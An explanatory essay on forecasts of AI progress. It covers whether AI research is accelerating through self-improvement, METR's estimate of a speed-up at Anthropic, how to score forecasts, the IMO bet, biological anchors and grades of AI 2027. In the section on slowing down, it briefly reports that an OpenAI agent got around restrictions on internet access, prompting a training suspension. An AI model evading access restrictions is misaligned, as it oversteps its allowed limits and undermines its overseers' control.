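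AI companies have plenty of code that nobody has had time to improve, so even an AI system that can make only the easy improvements is worth a lot to them. Each new model can also make harder improvements than the last. Progress would keep accelerating only if AI's research ability grew faster than the remaining improvements got harder to make, that is, if *r* is high enough.

Choosing what to work on is one of the harder parts of AI research to automate. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Clark doubts that AIs can yet invent radically new ideas, but he thinks they may not need to. He says the field mostly advances when engineers enlarge a system, see what breaks and fix it, with rare exceptions such as the transformer.

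AIs are still worse than people at some of the routine work, though. Clark cites a test in which AI agents further train small open models to do better on standard exams. By April 2026, the best agents' models scored 25–28%, compared with 51% for versions that human experts had trained.

### What the AI companies' figures show

AI companies have published several measures of how much research their models do, and most of them measure activity. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the amount of code each Anthropic engineer added per day grew about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. An OpenAI chart described by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on these agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.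 That is about $150,000 over a working year, so OpenAI evidently believes the agents are useful. But a company can generate eight times as much code, or spend far more on agents, without making discoveries much faster.

Anthropic's best-known figure, reported in September 2026, is that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings behind the figure. The figure doesn't show how much faster the research went, since a company can hand over a quarter of its work and save little time if people have to check all of it. In September, Anthropic still had not found a sustained doubling of its research pace.

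METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. Its report of November 5, 2026 estimates that AI progress has sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), based on Anthropic's version of the ECI. Allowing for doubts about the index itself, METR puts the speed-up between 1.3 and 3. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, lists two slightly earlier estimates from Anthropic, of at least 1.5 and about 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. The scores of the released models alone could still fit a steady trend with one jump at Mythos.

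METR is confident that faster growth in training computing did not cause the speed-up, and guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of it. The effect on research must have been larger than the overall 1.9-fold speed-up, because progress also depends on computing power, whose growth did not speed up. If training computing grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency used to triple each year, efficiency would have to improve about three times as fast as before to make overall progress 1.9 times as fast.

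The staff themselves reported far more. In informal polls in October, they estimated that Anthropic's newest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive, about double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them little thought and because a company speeds up less than the individuals in it.

If staff productivity had doubled between those two models, the feedback might already sustain itself by Cunningham and colleagues' standard. With *r* at 1, this requires that the newest model score no more than about 4.5 ECI points above Mythos 5 and that research effort grow as much as staff productivity did. METR's doubts about the polls are a good reason not to believe this yet. Carefully timed trials with successive models would be a far better test.

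METR's finding therefore shows that the feedback exists but not that it sustains itself. Good assistants could make a company's research several times as fast once, and it might then stay at that speed without accelerating further. Noahpinion points out that the study relies on private data and a private index, so readers have to take much of it on trust. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the latest year look better by comparison. However, the study could understate the speedup if Anthropic is about to automate more of the work.

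Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown rivals how to go faster. That is a reasonable motive, but Anthropic also has a stake in the result. It is preparing to go public, and investors like a product that improves quickly. Its chief executive is also campaigning for an industry-wide slowdown, which evidence of acceleration helps to justify. METR has no AI to sell, so its judgement is worth more than Anthropic's, although it could see only what Anthropic chose to show it.

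### From research to sales and hiring

Even runaway progress in AI research might do little for a company that sells soda or insurance. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities useful in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop requires only the narrow ones. An AI could keep getting better at making training cheaper, and its successors could excel at mathematics and programming, while hardly improving at hiring or judging what customers want. In one survey the economists cite, nine in ten of over 5,000 executives said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms in the past three years.

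Clark thinks the evidence from AI research also points to AIs that can run businesses by themselves, and he expects to see companies made up mostly of computers, with very few people. But his evidence comes almost entirely from tests of coding and experiments, and AI-run shops and cafés have done much worse. While Claude was speeding up Anthropic's research, Luna, an agent built on Claude, was losing money on a gift shop.

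One way the gains could still spread is through practice environments for reinforcement learning. Patel expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times as many of these as exist today. Some could simulate sales calls or job interviews, and because AIs would build them, they would not obviously count as human help under Byrnes's criterion. But AIs can't check a simulated customer just by running it, as they can with a training program. They have to compare it with real customers.

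The second way is for automated research to discover a better learning algorithm. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI trying to raise its test scores might find one that learns from very little data and updates its own weights while at work. This is close to the ability Byrnes says LLMs lack. With such an algorithm, AI could go quite suddenly from struggling with a shop to running a large firm, even though the research behind it had been narrow. No one has shown that this is likely, but it is a serious possibility because AI companies would direct a huge automated workforce at this problem.

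Change could also be drastic without a runaway. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that once AIs can meaningfully replace human researchers, the world could see a century of technological progress in a decade. They think this would hold without any feedback in software, and even if computing power soon stopped growing. Many firms would then face new products and rivals every few months, whether or not an AI could run a firm.

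### Forecasts, and the effect of slowing down

In May 2026, Clark estimated a 60% or greater chance that an AI that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor" would exist by the end of 2028. He did not expect this in 2026, but thought that within a year or two an AI might train a successor to a smaller, less advanced model. As a co-founder of Anthropic, he has a financial stake in people believing him, though he says he reached his view reluctantly and mostly from public information.

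Clark's number isn't a probability of a rapid takeoff, because an AI could build its successor without help and still do so no faster than a human team, or each generation could be harder to improve than the last. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 study that surveyed experts and superforecasters about acceleration itself. The median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Those odds now look low, since METR's finding suggests that Anthropic had already reached nearly double its normal speed by October 2026. thezvi goes further and says that a naive extrapolation puts AI research without humans less than a year away, but that date is a guess because there is only a year of faster progress to extrapolate from.

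Most such forecasts assume that nobody slows down on purpose, but in 2026 some companies did. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, then suspended training of its most capable models with tools in September after one of its agents got around restrictions on internet access. Anthropic halted some of its riskier training for several weeks. That month Dario Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump did not. A pause of a few weeks delays the forecast date by a few weeks at most, and if only one company pauses, the first automated researcher may come from another. A lasting slowdown would matter much more. Noahpinion estimates that halving the pace of progress would move a forecast date of 2028 to 2030, and one of 2032 to 2037.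 Anyone who uses a full-speed forecast therefore has to combine it with the chance of a slowdown. For example, a forecaster might give automated research a 50% chance by the end of 2027 at full speed and 10% under a serious slowdown. If the forecaster thinks such a slowdown is 40% likely, the overall chance is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%.

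## What do track records say about such forecasts?

Most forecasts of automated research and AI-run companies can't be checked for years, but the dates for many older AI forecasts have already passed. Forecasters have often underestimated how well AI would do on tests and how much customers would pay for it. Their predictions of when it would do people's work without help have more often been too early.

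### Scoring a forecast

To score a forecast, a judge needs a question with a clear answer, a stated probability, and a rule that turns the probability and the outcome into a number. The Brier score is a simple rule of this kind:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over all forecasts. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report a score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best LLM in their sample, and find that superforecasters still did slightly better.

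The log score, on which Metaculus bases its ranking of AI forecasters, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes false certainty more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event happens, forecasts of 1% and 10% earn similar Brier scores, 0.98 and 0.81, but the log score penalizes the 1% forecast twice as much as the 10% one. Under either rule, forecasters can expect the best score if they state the probability they believe.

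### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

In November 2021, while arguing about takeoff, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a question on which they disagreed and which would have an answer before ASI arrived. They struggled to find one. Yudkowsky listed things that seemed more likely if Christiano was right than if he himself was, but these included a four-year doubling of the world economy and a $10 trillion training run, neither of which would resolve the dispute soon. They ended up choosing the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six very hard problems.

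Christiano (2022) recorded the terms of his bet with Yudkowsky in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad could win gold, within the students' time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and Yudkowsky gave no figure for that.

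An AI won gold in July 2025, at the last contest that counted. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that Google DeepMind's model solved five of the six problems within the time limit, and that the Olympiad's coordinators gave it 35 points out of 42. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025) gives the same score for an OpenAI model, whose answers three former medallists marked. Neither model solved the sixth and hardest problem, but Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

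| | If an AI wins gold | If none does |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score for Christiano's 8% | 0.85 | 0.006 |
| Brier score for Yudkowsky's 16% | 0.71 | 0.026 |
| How far the outcome favours one of them | Yudkowsky, by 2 to 1 | Christiano, by 1.1 to 1 |

For each outcome, the bottom row divides the higher of the two men's probabilities by the lower: 16% by 8% for a gold medal, and 92% by 84% for none. After the gold medal, someone who had thought both men equally likely to be right about AI could move to two-to-one odds on Yudkowsky, or 67%. Ten such wins in a row would give odds of about a thousand to one, but he has won only once. Both men thought a gold medal unlikely, so a forecaster who had said 50% would have scored better than either.

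Even doubling the weight given to Yudkowsky may be too much. Christiano first suggested that readers do this if Yudkowsky won, but withdrew the suggestion because neither of them had thought carefully about the question. Christiano recalled in a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he had at first considered 2025 out of reach. He raised his estimate within a week after looking at old problems and medal thresholds, without any news about AI, so the 8% partly depended on how well he remembered the contest.

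The bet also tested little of the two men's disagreement about takeoff. Christiano pointed out in 2022 that few people were investing in automated theorem proving, so the result would not show whether progress is smooth in fields that attract a lot of money. He did say that a gold medal would raise his own probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that AI advances through bursts of engineering rather than steady scaling. But DeepMind's systems had already reached the silver standard a year before the gold, though they needed two to three days of computing. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the 2025 exam had only one hard problem instead of the usual two. With a more typical exam, the same models might have missed gold and Christiano might have won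 the bet.

### Test scores have mostly come in high

Alexander Wei, who announced OpenAI's gold medal, was far too pessimistic. In 2021 his doctoral adviser had him forecast AI's score in July 2025 on MATH, a set of competition problems. He predicted 30% and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

Experts have made similar mistakes. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that both specialists and superforecasters underestimated progress on MATH and on two tests of knowledge and reading, MMLU and QuaLITY. On the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming-contest problems, GPT-5.2 reached 33% in late 2025, a score that experts had not expected until 2030, according to AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 hits 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025). The comparison is inexact because the organisers keep adding problems, and a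 score on one set may not carry over to another. Forecasts also varied widely within the Institute's panel, where the top quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

People who follow AI closely did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the forecasts of 421 survey respondents. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030.

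| Test | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, two were well below the result and one was too high. The Cybench forecast missed by the most, and the reasons people gave for their predictions suggest why. Some had ignored the existing trend because the test looked difficult, and others expected AI companies to withhold alarming scores.

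### Surveys that keep moving

Most AGI forecasts can't be checked yet, but how forecasters have changed their minds is informative. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reports that AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. In the December 2024 survey, that date was 2042.

Superforecasters seem to have moved further. *Futures of Intelligence* also cites an earlier panel of 43 superforecasters who gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070. The Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters now give it an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it arrives at all, a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. Together, these figures imply a 40% chance by 2047, 23 years sooner than in the earlier forecast. The two panels had different members and used different definitions, which may explain part of the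 gap.

Forecasters who keep revising in the same direction probably haven't revised far enough, because they should already have made any revision they can predict. Metaculus forecasts have not moved steadily in one direction. In February 2026, the median forecast was July 2033 for the first general AI system and February 2028 for "weakly general AI", an easier milestone. By late July, the date for general AI had moved nine months earlier, and the date for weakly general AI had moved six months later. Neither change is large compared with the forecasters' uncertainty.

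### The biological anchors model

One of the most detailed forecasts of AI also now seems to have predicted a date that was much too late. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that transforms the economy, using biological reference points such as the computation in a human lifetime. She then estimated when a developer could afford that much, based on projections of developers' spending, the price of computing, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount required. Her central estimate was in the 2050s.

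Scott Alexander reassessed Cotra's model in 2026, and a reader quotes his verdict in the discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computing, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. But she had assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, and Alexander puts the real figure at 200%. Over five years, efficiency grows 3.7-fold at 30% a year and 243-fold at 200%. On those figures, the model underestimated what a given amount of hardware could do by a factor of 65 after five years, and the factor would exceed 4,000 after ten.

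Cotra's figure came mainly from one study, by Hernandez and Brown, of how much less computing developers needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program. Later research found that efficiency grows much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like AlexNet's, where researchers have already made the obvious savings. Cotra had said she was least certain of this input and had rounded it down where others might round up.

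Readers of Astral Codex Ten disagreed about whether a bad number was the whole explanation. One suspected that Cotra had settled on the 2050s because they sounded respectable, and that if she had started with faster algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to keep the date. Alexander replied that no other study of algorithmic progress existed at the time and that her other inputs were about right. The reader answered that when Cotra later shortened her forecast, she made about five changes, none of which was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. This doesn't establish her motives, and Alexander's account is more charitable and better documented. But the reader has shown that a reasonable person could have used the same model to get an earlier date. Extrapolations of METR's time horizon are open to the same criticism, since a forecaster can move their dates by years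 by choosing a different doubling time.

### Predictions that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027* contains enough numbers for its authors to check it against events. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they concluded that measured progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, averaged over categories. Counting all 15 predictions equally gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, which they thought deserved less weight.

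The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. Its annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The length of coding task that AI could complete with 80% reliability grew 1.04 times as fast as one version of the authors' model predicted, but only 0.66 times as fast as shown in a graph they had published, which contained an error.

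*AI 2027* appeared in April 2025 and has AI go from automating all coding to ASI during 2027, or between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, dividing both numbers by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, which would put these events between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, they would run from August 2027 to the end of 2028. The authors preferred mid-2028 to mid-2030 because they expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly than before.

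The scenario has fared worse than its writers' own forecast. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) quotes Lifland as saying that the scenario's dates were similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By the time they published, their rough median for an AI that could do any coding task as well as the best engineers was 2028, while the scenario had it in March 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, such an AI would arrive in March 2028, so their 2028 forecast was holding up well in early 2026. By then, however, they had replaced it with dates up to several years later. Their timelines became "slightly shorter" in August 2026, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and much shorter in November.

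The worst grades may also be out of date. The scenario predicted that AI would speed up AI software research 1.9-fold by the end of 2026, and progress towards that scored only 17%. A reply on the blog Second Thoughts explains that this was mostly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. METR's later finding at Anthropic suggests that AI now helps there at least as much as the scenario predicted. Press reports also put annualized revenue at both OpenAI and Anthropic above the $55 billion that the scenario predicted for its leading company for 2026.

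Dario Amodei's best-known forecast about programming has done worse. In March 2025 he said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* (2026) grades this as false "in the relevant sense" for September 2025, on the ground that lines of code are the wrong measure. Amodei had not said whose code he meant or how to count it, so the claim failed the first requirement for scoring, and its defenders can still dispute the grade. But an outsider who had planned for programmers to be nearly redundant by that autumn would have been badly wrong.

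Taylor's collection gives a wider sample. Of the 12 predictions about 2025 that she grades, nine were too optimistic about AI, one was partly correct, one was correct and one was too pessimistic. The pessimistic one was her own 2023 prediction that LLMs would still fail at a kind of word puzzle. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which she marks as mostly false. In 2025 he predicted that superintelligence would arrive that year or, "for sure", the next.

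Taylor calls her list a "convenience sample", so nine out of 12 may be less damning than it sounds. She chose specific, short-term predictions that she had come across. People who make striking short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive results, and predictions that little will happen attract less attention. Only one of the 12 forecasters gave a probability. He put a 60% chance on an OpenAI model solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved questions in mathematics, in 2025. None did, so his Brier score was 0.36, only moderately worse than the 0.25 he would have scored with a 50% forecast.

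### The sceptics' results

Thane Ruthenis made the opposite forecast in *A Bear Case*, published in the same month as Amodei's claim. He hedged several of his predictions and gave few dates, so the grades below require some judgement.

| Prediction, March 2025 | What had happened by late 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Much larger pretraining runs will bring only subtle improvements | Early in 2026, AI Futures Project guessed that nobody had yet run one substantially larger than GPT-4.5's | Untested |
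| AI will probably beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | The best score was 40.7% then; GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest problems in September 2026 | Too fast, by about eight months |
| RL won't help much where answers are hard to check | Models wrote valid Olympiad proofs in ordinary language, but were weak on METR's tests of judgement | Partly right |
| Agents will keep breaking down once a task becomes complex | METR's 50% horizon rose to at least 16 hours, while agents kept failing in shops and cafés | Wrong for software, right so far for businesses |
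| By the end of 2025, evidence will have all but ruled out other views | METR's 50% horizon grew about sevenfold in the year after o1 | Wrong |
| LLMs will be useful tools in the 2030s, but not AGI | People still supervise them in nearly all valuable work | Open |

Ruthenis was wrong mainly about how far agents would get in software. His mistake on FrontierMath was in the opposite direction, because he thought the test "not that difficult", though he allowed that it might take years. He also said that if AI solved mathematics, the rest of his predictions might no longer hold. A high score on FrontierMath does not mean AI has solved mathematics, but AI is much closer to doing so than it was in 2025.

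By his own count in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Gary Marcus did far better, with 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 coming true. Taylor independently marks one of them correct, that no system would manage more than four of ten difficult tasks, such as understanding a novel in depth, by the end of the year. But several of Marcus's predictions said that something would not happen within twelve months, and such predictions are usually right. For example, someone who predicts every year that AGI will not arrive that year will be right until the year it does. To show foresight, Marcus would have to do better than a forecaster who always predicts that things will stay roughly as they are.

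Epoch AI found that survey respondents who expected machines to outdo all workers by 2030 were about as accurate in their forecasts for 2025 as those who expected it later. Two people can agree about next year's AI test scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, if only one of them thinks the tests measure what matters.

### Tests, sales and jobs

Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Epoch AI, has suggested that models become impressive as quickly as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as quickly as people with long timelines predict. If so, forecasts of test scores should be about right or too low, and forecasts of economic effects should be too high.

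Revenue is the clearest exception. The survey's median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the companies reached $30.4 billion. The organisers had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but even tripling the true figure of about $6.4 billion, as the bolder respondents would have done, gives only $19.2 billion. *AI 2027* also underestimated revenue slightly. So people who were unusually excited about AI still underestimated its most easily measured economic effect.

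Other effects have fallen short of forecasts. Survey respondents thought that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Taylor's list includes a prediction that an agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, an admired set of predictions from 2021, Kokotajlo expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, and it did so in 2022. But the wave of AI propaganda that he expected did not appear, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, whose author helped write the AI 2027 scenario. Amodei's prediction of a one-person billion-dollar company has nearly come true.

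Sorting the forecasts by whether they require people to step back works better than sorting them by whether they concern tests or economics. Sales can grow very fast while people still correct the AI's mistakes, but a forecast that AI will replace half of office workers, or write nearly all the code, comes true only if people hand the work over. Forecasts have tended to be too low for work AI does with human help and too high for work it does alone. Byrnes's criterion is stated in revenue, but it allows no human intervention, so it belongs with the forecasts of work AI does alone.

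This pattern is based on perhaps a dozen cases, and how they came to light may partly explain it. The revenue forecasts come from a survey in which everyone had to give a number, while the boldest job forecasts come from enthusiasts on social media. The survey's respondents underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern, which suggests that temperament isn't the whole explanation. But nobody asked them when AI would do a whole job without supervision.

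### Why none of this tests the "brain in a box"

All of these forecasts concern LLMs or trends that LLMs have driven. Byrnes and the people who expect a gradual takeoff both predict that LLMs will keep improving and selling. Under the method used to score the Olympiad bet, an observation that both sides consider equally likely has a likelihood ratio of one to one, so no number of such observations would change the odds between the two views.

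Years in which nothing sudden happens are only slightly more informative. Suppose someone gives even odds to two views. The first is that such an AI has a 5% chance of appearing in any given year, and the second is that it will never appear. Five years without such an AI have a probability of 0.95⁵, or 77%, on the first view and 100% on the second, so the first view drops from 50% to 44%. Byrnes doubts that the new paradigm will arrive within five years of 2025, so on his forecast those years are even less informative.

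Cotra's method can't supply a date either. She could calculate when developers would be able to afford enough computing because she treated computing as the main obstacle. If Byrnes is right that training takes a thousandth of the computing GPT-4 used, developers have had enough for years and lack only the idea, and nobody can measure progress toward an undiscovered idea. Taylor's list includes one prediction of something similar, a small model that would match GPT-4 while constantly updating its own weights. The prediction's author expected this within six months, and it didn't happen, but that is little evidence against a forecast that runs to 2050.
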